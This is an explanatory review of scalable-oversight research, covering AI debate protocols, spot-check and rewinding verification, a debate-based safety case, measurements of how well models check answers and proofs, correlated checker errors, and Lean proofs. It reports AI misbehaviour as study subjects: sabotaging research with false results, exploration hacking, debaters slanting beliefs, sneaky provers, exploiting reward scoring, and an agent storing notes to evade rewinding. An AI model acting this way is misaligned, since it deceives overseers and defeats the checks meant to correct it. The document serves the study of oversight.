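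They did not expect the prime number example to cause trouble. The honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a flaw in the proof behind the primality test would be far easier than factoring the number, so not finding one is good evidence that the proof is sound. Bob could also multiply two large primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she declares a range free of factors when Bob knows that it contains one, he has shown that she makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. This second method works only if Bob can create problems whose answers he knows and that Alice cannot tell from the original. It's unclear how he would do this for an argument about an iceberg or a ball on a string.

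The physics debates also showed why experts may be unable to find an error in an argument about their own field. Physicists often know an answer because they have solved many similar problems. An argument for a layperson has to justify everything in small steps, and may use reasoning that the physicist's experience doesn't help with. An AI model could likewise know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the false step in a long argument written for people.

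Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough that someone could find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it would be wrong only if it had many flaws. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. The same limit applies to iterated amplification, in which a person may divide a question into parts that the AI assistants don't know how to answer.

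### Writing out every step

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which avoids obfuscation by giving up the gradual narrowing. Alice writes out every step of her argument in a form a person could judge, and Bob points to one he believes is false. The verifier asks a person about only that step. Bob can find an error by going through the steps, because none of them depends on a further argument that Alice hasn't written down.

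Suppose reviewing a set of contracts requires 10,000 judgements by a lawyer. Alice predicts all 10,000 answers, Bob disputes one, and the lawyer answers only that question. The number of human judgements stays constant as the number of steps in the argument, T, grows. The honest debater's work grows only in proportion to T log T, even if the opponent uses far more computing power. In another version, for questions on which people's answers vary, Alice predicts the probability of a "yes", and the verifier collects several answers to check whether her prediction is close enough.

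This method is practical only if Alice can write out the whole argument. In the software example, she would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. A model may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take a million steps to justify to a person. The complete argument would then have a billion steps. Alice could save work by justifying only the steps that Bob disputes, but then she could again claim to know things that neither of them can check.

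### Estimating instead of finding the error

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras returned to narrowing the debate to one subclaim at a time with *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong, by an amount that depends on how far off he was.

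Bob therefore no longer has to find the false step. Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. For simplicity, let a person now judge whichever subclaim Alice picks. If she says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

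0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

She can't profit from an error that she can't locate either.

The main theorem extends this to debates with many levels. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. He does this by repeatedly adjusting his estimates wherever Alice could have exploited them, and he needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

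To win, an honest Alice must know the correct answer to every subclaim that might come up, and her argument must be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. If a random 50 of the 200 are wrong, each favourable study has a 25 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail because 150 of 300 is not a majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true and a random one is wrong, each subclaim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is again certain to fail, so ρ is 10, the highest value possible with ten subclaims.

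Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d levels, an honest Alice with a ρ-stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). A dishonest Alice can expect no more than that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. Developers could therefore tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked. The 2025 version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three further authors found the error and corrected it for the 2026 version.

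The protocol rejects some true arguments. If the only practical ways to divide an argument are unstable, the judge cannot distinguish it from an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion, so Alice loses even if she is right. This preserves soundness but gives up some completeness, as did Christiano's proposal to send unclear work back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should distrust an argument that depends on an exact combination of many imprecise judgements.

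Their view is reasonable for medical evidence, where many studies support one conclusion, but a single exception refutes a safety claim such as "this program has no hidden flaw". Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support such a claim with many tests, so that the claim does not depend on any single test. This helps with ordinary bugs but offers little protection against a flaw that someone planted to appear on only one input in 10^19.

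The theorem is also far from practical use. Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor alone is about one billion. UK AISI lists further open problems: the protocol no longer lets debaters answer each other with counterarguments, and the proof that an honest Alice can win assumes she estimates probabilities accurately enough to know which subclaim to pursue.

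### When a few false answers cannot change the result

All these debates need a second model that is able and willing to oppose the first. Chen and colleagues asked when a single prover is enough, even if it is dishonest. It is not enough for some procedures that consult an oracle. If the result depends on each of a million human answers, one false answer can change it, so the verifier would have to check them all. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof system with one prover can cover all such procedures.

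Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when no more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are false. To get a wrong result accepted, the prover must then give false answers to more than that fraction of the questions, which makes the lie easy to detect. If a wrong result requires at least 5 percent false answers, the probability that 90 random checks miss all of them is at most

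0.95^90 ≈ 0.0099

or about 1 percent. This holds whether the computation asks 10,000 questions or a billion. If a wrong result needed only 1 percent false answers, the same confidence would take 459 checks, and if it needed 30 percent, 13 would be enough.

The verifier also has to make sure that Alice doesn't change her answers after learning which ones it will check. In one protocol, Alice lists every question in the procedure with the answer she says a person would give, then sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents her from altering it later. With the answers written down, the rest of the procedure is an ordinary computation that doesn't need the oracle, so Alice can use established methods to prove that the listed answers lead to her result. The verifier then chooses random entries, Alice reveals them, and a person answers those questions to see whether the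 answers match.

This protocol is secure only if Alice lacks the computing power to forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues also give versions without cryptography, but these require more work from the verifier. For oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial, they give a protocol that needs only one query and does not require robustness. It could apply to a database encoded as such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to describe human judgement as one.

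They consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement because people make mistakes, and a result that one mistaken answer can overturn is unreliable. Designers can make the result more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Repeating questions doesn't always help, though. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, one of which would ruin the buyer, and five people judge each clause. Three false answers about that clause are enough to change the verdict from "unfair" to "fair", but they are only 0.006 percent of the 50,000 answers. Ninety random checks would almost certainly miss them. Spot checks work well when a conclusion rests on a large body of evidence, but they are a poor way to verify that something contains no rare flaw.

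### Questioning a model that cannot remember

Developers can save an AI model's exact state, ask it a question, then restore that state and ask another, which they can't do with a person. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use this method in place of cryptography. Once Alice has worked out her list of answers, the verifier saves her state and asks for entry 17, then restores that state and asks for entry 902. Because Alice doesn't remember the first question, she can't adapt her second answer to it, just as she couldn't if she had written the whole list down in advance.

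The main theorem covers ε-robust computations. The verifier reads the description of the procedure once, before the first use. After that, its work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, and hardly at all on the size of the computation. It asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε. An honest prover always succeeds, and a dishonest one gets a wrong result accepted with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has. If the verifier repeats the protocol 26 times and accepts only if every run succeeds, that probability falls below one in a trillion.

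Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. A small classifier served as the oracle in place of a person. It received only six nonzero pixels of an image and identified the correct digit 59.4 percent of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels, checked each time whether it identified a given digit, such as a 5, and returned the majority answer. With 2^26 sets (about 67 million), computing the result directly took one oracle query per set, while the verifier needed 80 queries in total. For most of the smaller numbers of sets tested, the verifier needed about 76. In each case, a dishonest prover's chance of success was below one in a trillion.

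The number of queries stayed nearly constant because robustness stayed nearly constant. In a typical case, a wrong result required false answers to about 31 percent of the questions. The probability that 77 random checks would miss every false answer is 0.69^77, or about 4 × 10^-13. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. These times come from looking up answers that the classifier had given in advance. If each answer required running a large model or asking a person, the saving in queries would matter much more.

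The experiment shows that the protocol runs at this scale, but it doesn't show that useful tasks are robust. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images whose results were already fairly robust, and they note that a simple majority doesn't need a prover. The verifier could have estimated the result by looking at about as many random sets of pixels itself. A prover becomes necessary when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the experiment did neither.

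The guarantee also fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to an outside file or contact another computer might leave itself a note about the first question. Developers would have to block such channels during the check or rewind them along with the model.

### From a correct verdict to a safe system

A debater can influence people even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several ways to win, and can choose which true statements to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. It could use these choices to pass on information or encourage beliefs that have nothing to do with the question. They prove that, in one debate protocol, the amount of unrelated information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds,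 even if each statement is accurate enough to pass. Checking for a persistent slant across several rounds reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Developers would also have to show that a model trained by debate behaves well after training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. One copy of the system advises the staff but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre.

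The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth claim restricts where developers could use the system. If it makes 1,000 decisions between rounds of training and 1 percent are wrong, about ten bad decisions get through. A company can probably tolerate ten misleading research reports, but not ten actions that could each cause a disaster. Unlike the proof for the water tank, the safety case only limits how often the system fails.

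The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never use a powerful counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. One of their ideas for detecting it in Alice is to stop training her while training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. For the second claim, they rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent obfuscated arguments, but they wrote before its definition of stability was corrected. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for a system's safety this way, but they expect better techniques to help.

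The second claim also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. As Irving explains, the theory of debate starts from a procedure that would give a safe answer if people carried it out in full, and debate only makes that procedure practical. Random mistakes do limited damage to a robust procedure. But if most people make the same mistake about a certain kind of question, asking more people won't correct it, and an honest debater who gives the right answer will lose.

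## How much easier checking is for people and for AI models: the measurements

The theory of debate assumes that a judge can settle a small question correctly. Only experiments can show how often real judges do, and how much easier they find checking work than producing it. The measured advantage of checking is large in some subjects and close to zero in others. It also depends on whether the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the producer.

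### Choosing the best of many answers

Researchers usually measure the advantage as the *generation–verification gap*. A model answers each question n times and a verifier selects one answer, a procedure called *best-of-n*. The gap is the accuracy gained over taking the first answer.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer is correct with probability

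0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.82

The gap is therefore 22 percentage points. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this quantity *verifier gain* and prefer it to the verifier's accuracy. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a verifier that accepts all its answers is 90 percent accurate but has zero gain.

The formula assumes that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. If the model always gets the same 40 percent of questions wrong, the verifier can flag doubtful answers, but further attempts won't improve them. Lu and colleagues compared the formula with actual results for 144 pairs of models and found that it predicted the gains more accurately as they allowed more attempts, up to ten.

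Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answer each question 100 times in four sets of mathematics and exam questions. They then compared ways of selecting one answer:

| Selection method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-checking | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
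| Combination of 33 AI verifiers | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

The combination gave more weight to verifiers that seemed more accurate, estimating accuracy mainly from how their verdicts agreed. It scored 19.3 points higher than the first answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the remaining distance to a perfect verifier the "generation–verification gap", which was 4.2 points here. A large gap is a bad result under this definition, but some papers define the term so that a large gap is a good one.

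The perfect verifier is also a generous standard. Three of the four sets are multiple-choice, so 100 attempts will often include the right option by luck, and only an answer key could identify it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a single small verifier to imitate the combination. It had less than a hundredth of the parameters of the model whose answers it judged, yet it kept about 98 percent of the combination's accuracy. They trained and tested it on questions from the same sets, so the result shows that a small verifier can do well on familiar kinds of question. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that adding a verifier let small models come close to larger ones on easier problems, while the largest model kept its lead on hard ones.

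### When a model checks its own work

The table shows no gain from self-checking, although earlier results had looked more promising. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had models filter their own answers and found a large gain on Sudoku for the biggest models, but almost none on trivia.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 newer models on nine tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of models from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own answers.

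One reason the gap is small for self-checking is that recent models already check their work while they answer. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73 percent from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2 percent from two older families. A second check adds little if the model has already corrected the errors it can recognise. A small gap for self-checking therefore doesn't show that checking an answer is as hard as producing one.

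The other, more worrying reason is that the more a wrong solution resembled the verifier's own, the more likely the verifier was to accept it. Training in reasoning improved the Qwen3 models' own answers by 35 percentage points but also made them more likely to approve their own mistakes.

Results vary between models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that a second look helped a Qwen model with seven billion parameters recognise which of its answers to trust, but made a DeepSeek model of similar size worse at this on a test of common misconceptions.

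Training can make a model better at checking answers without making it much better at producing them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a perfect verifier while its probability of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a model that almost never found the answer before training will still almost never find it. In an experiment, small models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once. The models judged new cases with at least 98 percent accuracy but did not learn to find such routes.

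Learning to check solutions can still help a model produce them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained three models only to judge their own solutions. They improved at solving problems about as much as models trained to solve them, and their reasoning was much shorter.

### Mathematics and facts

Across Lu and colleagues' nine tasks, all compared on a single measure, verification helped most on Sudoku, 3-SAT, and school and competition mathematics. It helped less on questions about science, social science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

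Verification also helped little with multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). A checker can multiply both the proposed product and the original matrices by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes far fewer steps than a full multiplication. Lu and colleagues therefore are mistaken when they explain that verifying the product offers no shortcut. A model benefits from the shortcut only if it uses this method.

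*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports a different result for factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, and it produced the correct score half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones. If two people give different scores and one is right, the model will accept only the correct score with probability 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70 percent. It will accept only the false one with probability 0.2 × 0.12, or 2.4 percent.

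This result is compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia because the two tests used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores, while a model that filters its own answers has to reject the errors it rated most plausible. The comparison also favours checking because a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a random guess at a score almost never is. So a model can help settle a disagreement between two people and still be bad at spotting errors in its own recall.

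Davidson and colleagues also taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models could recognise each fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer much faster than the ability to recognise it. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. A model used as a checker in this way is least reliable on claims that used to be true but are now false.

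Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are harder to judge than final answers. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs that AI models had written for university-level problems, and mathematicians marked the errors in each. The table shows how well four models wrote and checked proofs. The last column counts only rejections whose explanation agreed well enough with the experts' analysis.

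| Model | Undergraduate problems proved | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 proved almost three times as many problems as gpt-oss-120b but was no better at rejecting flawed proofs. If half the submitted proofs were correct, about 39 percent of those that Claude accepted would contain a serious error, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5.5. These proofs are harder to judge than average because Kong and colleagues favoured those on which an automatic checker gave inconsistent verdicts. The columns for proving and checking therefore don't show which task is easier, but they show that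 ability at one poorly predicts ability at the other.

Kong and colleagues' own checker reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds the proof correct every time. If errors were independent across readings, a flaw that the checker missed half the time would get past all eight readings only 0.4 percent of the time. But repeated reading also rejects more correct proofs. If the checker wrongly rejected 3 percent of them on each reading, it would reject about 22 percent over eight. Rereading also doesn't catch a flaw that the checker misses every time.

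Weaker models are better at checking easier proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10 percent less accurate than leading models at judging competition proofs. The small models were also up to 25 percent less consistent, but one of them matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when given more specific instructions.

These error rates affect estimates of how well AI can write proofs, because AI checkers now grade many of the tests. In *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a test of research-level computer science, the best model scored 71 percent according to an AI verifier. Human experts had supplied 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs to help design the verifier's instructions. For example, if 60 percent of a model's proofs were correct, and a verifier accepted 95 percent of those and 30 percent of the flawed ones, the model would score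 69 percent. Proofs in Lean avoid this problem, though someone still has to check that the theorem is the intended one.

### Bugs in code and flaws in research

Christiano and Leike expected that people who cannot find a bug would still recognise it once an AI model pointed it out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). People inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then compared critiques of it, so they knew at least one error that a good critique should mention.

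CriticGPT caught more bugs than the paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". People preferred its critiques 63 percent of the time in one comparison on bugs that nobody had inserted deliberately. The paper's summary gives this figure for a comparison with human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives it for a comparison with ChatGPT's critiques.

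The experiment supports Christiano's view for bugs that someone had already inserted or caught. It provides much less evidence about Wentworth's concern, flaws that people fail to recognise even with help, because a critique had to convince a person to count as a success.

OpenAI later put the idea into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer examines every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. OpenAI reports that the reviewer finds more real bugs and raises fewer false alarms when it can read the whole code base and run the code. This confirms that critiques are useful in practice, but developers can react only to the comments they receive, so their approval doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Leike thought an overseer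 might have to give up the advantage of running code if the code could contain an attack.

For research judgement, nobody has a comparable measure of how much easier checking is, because experts often disagree about which work is good. *Tampered ML* (2026) avoids this problem by taking published machine learning experiments and planting a realistic flaw in each design. Human reviewers first choose the sounder version without knowing which is the original, then judge whether the planted flaw is real and important. AI models have to detect the flaw. This can measure how well the models notice mistakes of method, but not whether they can tell an important research question from a trivial one.

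Experience with AI reviewers at scientific conferences is mixed. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where some participants complained in written feedback about factual errors and misreadings of papers.

AI critiques may also influence the people who are supposed to judge them. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, who had worked independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish an effect, but the result suggests that reviewers who have read the same critique may agree because they have all adopted the opinion in it. That would be a problem for treating agreement as evidence of good judgement, as Leike did with conference reviews.

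### Debates before human judges

Debate should reduce this danger, since a second model can challenge the first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent without help.

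*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether rhetoric could sway such judges. The researchers used AI models to write 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as logical fallacies, needless jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

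Manipulation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It helped both the side accusing the innocent suspect and the side accusing the culprit. Manipulation may be weaker in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only texts that had swayed at least one AI judge. The study was too small to show which styles were effective.

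Only 30 percent of the judges who saw a manipulated debate could say which side was manipulating them. These judges chose the manipulative side 48 percent of the time, while the judges who couldn't identify it chose it 63 percent of the time.

Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and all debates about a given story used the same speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. Overall, the judges did little better than chance.

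The results probably differ from those of the 2024 experiment because the judges lacked different things. Khan's judges needed facts from a text they could not see, and the debaters could supply them. In the detective stories, both sides accepted the same facts and disagreed about what they meant. A dispute about whether an AI system's odd behaviour was an accident or a deception would be more like the detective stories.

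### Rewarding each step

Developers can also train the producer with a checker called a reward model, which scores the producer's answers. They train an *outcome reward model* on whether final answers were correct, and a *process reward model* on people's verdicts on each step. The second method resembles the process supervision that Ought proposed.

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared process and outcome reward models in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). For each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, each model chose one of 1,860 solutions. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4 percent. The most common answer was correct for 69.6 percent.

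Later work found limits to this result. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had tried process rewards but found that steps are hard to define and that a model can learn to exploit the scoring. Kong and colleagues found that labels like Lightman's, which stop at the first mistake, can miss the error that ruins a proof, because the first mistake may be a slip in notation and the fatal one may come much later. Their experts therefore read each proof to the end and marked fatal and repairable errors separately.

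In theory, feedback on steps can help far more than these scores show. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that a process verifier can make an intractable task tractable. The verifier in the theorem decides whether an unfinished text has any continuation that would satisfy the requirement.

A 100-bit password shows how much a process verifier can help. A generator that guesses at random, and learns only whether a complete guess is right, needs about 2^100 (roughly 10^30) guesses on average. With a process verifier, it can guess one bit at a time, keep the bit if the verifier approves it and guess again if not. This takes two guesses per bit on average, or about 200 for the whole password.

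But building the verifier may be as hard as the original task. For 3-SAT, the verifier would have to decide whether a partial choice of true and false values could still satisfy the formula, and anyone who could do that quickly could also solve the problem quickly. Mistakes also accumulate, so a verifier with a 1 percent chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. The paper's experiments suggest that letting the generator erase its last few words and try again is a partial remedy.

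### Training solutions that people can follow

A person may be unable to check a solution that a reward model scores highly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model to convince a much weaker one that its solutions to school mathematics problems were right. The strong model sometimes acted as a "helpful" prover, which had to give correct solutions, and sometimes as a "sneaky" prover, which had to make wrong solutions look right. The weak model learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

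As training went on, people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, which suggests that solutions clear to a weak model are often clear to people too. But they also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so a developer has to make sure to deploy only the helpful prover.

The nearest recent successor, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), applies part of this idea to much harder mathematics. A verifier learns to find problems in proofs, and another check makes sure the problems it reports are real. Training rewards the generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proof before submitting it. As the generator improves, the developers use more computing power for verification to label new proofs that are hard to judge, then train the verifier on them. The method produced strong results in competition mathematics, which confirms that a verifier can be used to improve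 a generator. But *DeepSeekMath-V2* has no sneaky prover and doesn't measure whether people find the proofs easier to follow.

### Wei's verifier's law

Wei generalises from such successes to "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track solution quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Verifiability helps because training consists of a huge number of attempts, and each check provides information about how to improve the model.

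The law implies that AI will progress unevenly and be much better at tasks that have quick checks. Wei's example of a task without a quick check is proposing a new diet. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that is good for people would take years. He adds that preparation can make some checks easier. Reading code to see whether it works is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, a computer can run them on any number of attempts.

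His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. As he notes, benchmarks that are slow or difficult to score rarely become popular, so this record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have failed. The law is plausible for reinforcement learning, but the record doesn't show how far abilities learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks.

If skills learned on easily checked tasks carry over, an AI system may become good at work that nobody can check quickly, such as safety research. If they don't, developers will be tempted to train on a measurable substitute, such as whether a diet plan pleases its readers. But an overseer can spend longer on each check than a developer can, because training needs millions of quick verdicts, while a decision about whether to follow one important plan may justify months of checking.

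### Too little time to check

The amount of work to check matters as well as how hard each item is to check. If the output of AI systems doubles every year and a company's reviewers can read all of it today, the same reviewers will be able to read only about 3 percent of it in five years, even if checking each item remains a thousand times easier than producing it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. Their paper is an economic model and measures neither cost.

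Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use unchecked work anyway, because the companies keep the profits while others bear part of the risk. They also predict a shortage of qualified checkers, because AI is taking over the routine work that juniors used to learn from to become experts.

AI checkers could relieve the shortage, but only if they catch errors that the producer missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of AI judge that is not a language model.

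Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the damage. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each accept 20 percent of false claims (p₁ = p₂ = 0.2) and their errors are independent, 4 percent of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to 9.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 8.2 percent.

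Those two correlations are averages for pairs of models within a family and across families, which Gorbett and colleagues measured by reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Choosing a checker from another family reduced the rate of shared error only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. When they read the verdicts a second way, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them. The checkers' accuracy affected the rate more than their family did.

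Lu and colleagues found a clear benefit from using a checker from another model family, but they tested models on solutions that other models had written. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same prepared claims. A checker from another family may therefore avoid favouring its own style of reasoning but still share many of the producer's false beliefs.

Gorbett and colleagues show that logic can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If two models each label both "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72" as true, both models must be wrong about one of the claims. This check misses cases where both models label the false claim true and the true one false, because those verdicts are consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors from the models' internal activity. Given one shared error and one correct verdict, it ranked the error as more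 suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar data and about 65 percent of the time on new kinds of data, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

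## Whether a checked proof or program says what was meant

AI checkers often make the same mistakes as the models they check. A proof assistant avoids this problem because it is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules, regardless of how plausible a claim looks. Mathematics and software are therefore the easiest subjects to check. They are also a good test of what easy checking can achieve, since a flawless proof may prove something other than what people wanted to know.

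### How a proof assistant earns trust

Lean treats a statement and its proof as separate objects. Suppose someone defines a whole number n as even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k, and then states that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the two numbers are 2a and 2b, the proof has to give the k for their sum, which is a + b, and the steps that turn 2a + 2b into 2(a + b). Lean's *kernel*, a small core program, checks that every step follows one of its rules.

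The proof checker's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, since a model that writes nonsense only has to try again.

Someone who accepts a checked theorem still has to trust that the kernel applies its rules correctly, that the axioms (the assumptions every proof starts from) are acceptable, that the definitions mean what their names suggest, and that the statement is the intended one. Errors in definitions are easy to miss. If the example's definition of an even number used n = k instead of n = 2k, every number would count as even. The theorem about sums would still pass the check, but it would be worthless.

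Lean also lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains that mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean this way so that they could formalise results that depend on it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude has since proved the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which six checkers accept but no person has read. People can still rely on the theorem, as long as they understand its statement and the definitions in it.

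### What a Lean file proves

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, has been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024. His blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) sets out questions that a reader should ask before accepting a theorem because Lean has checked it.

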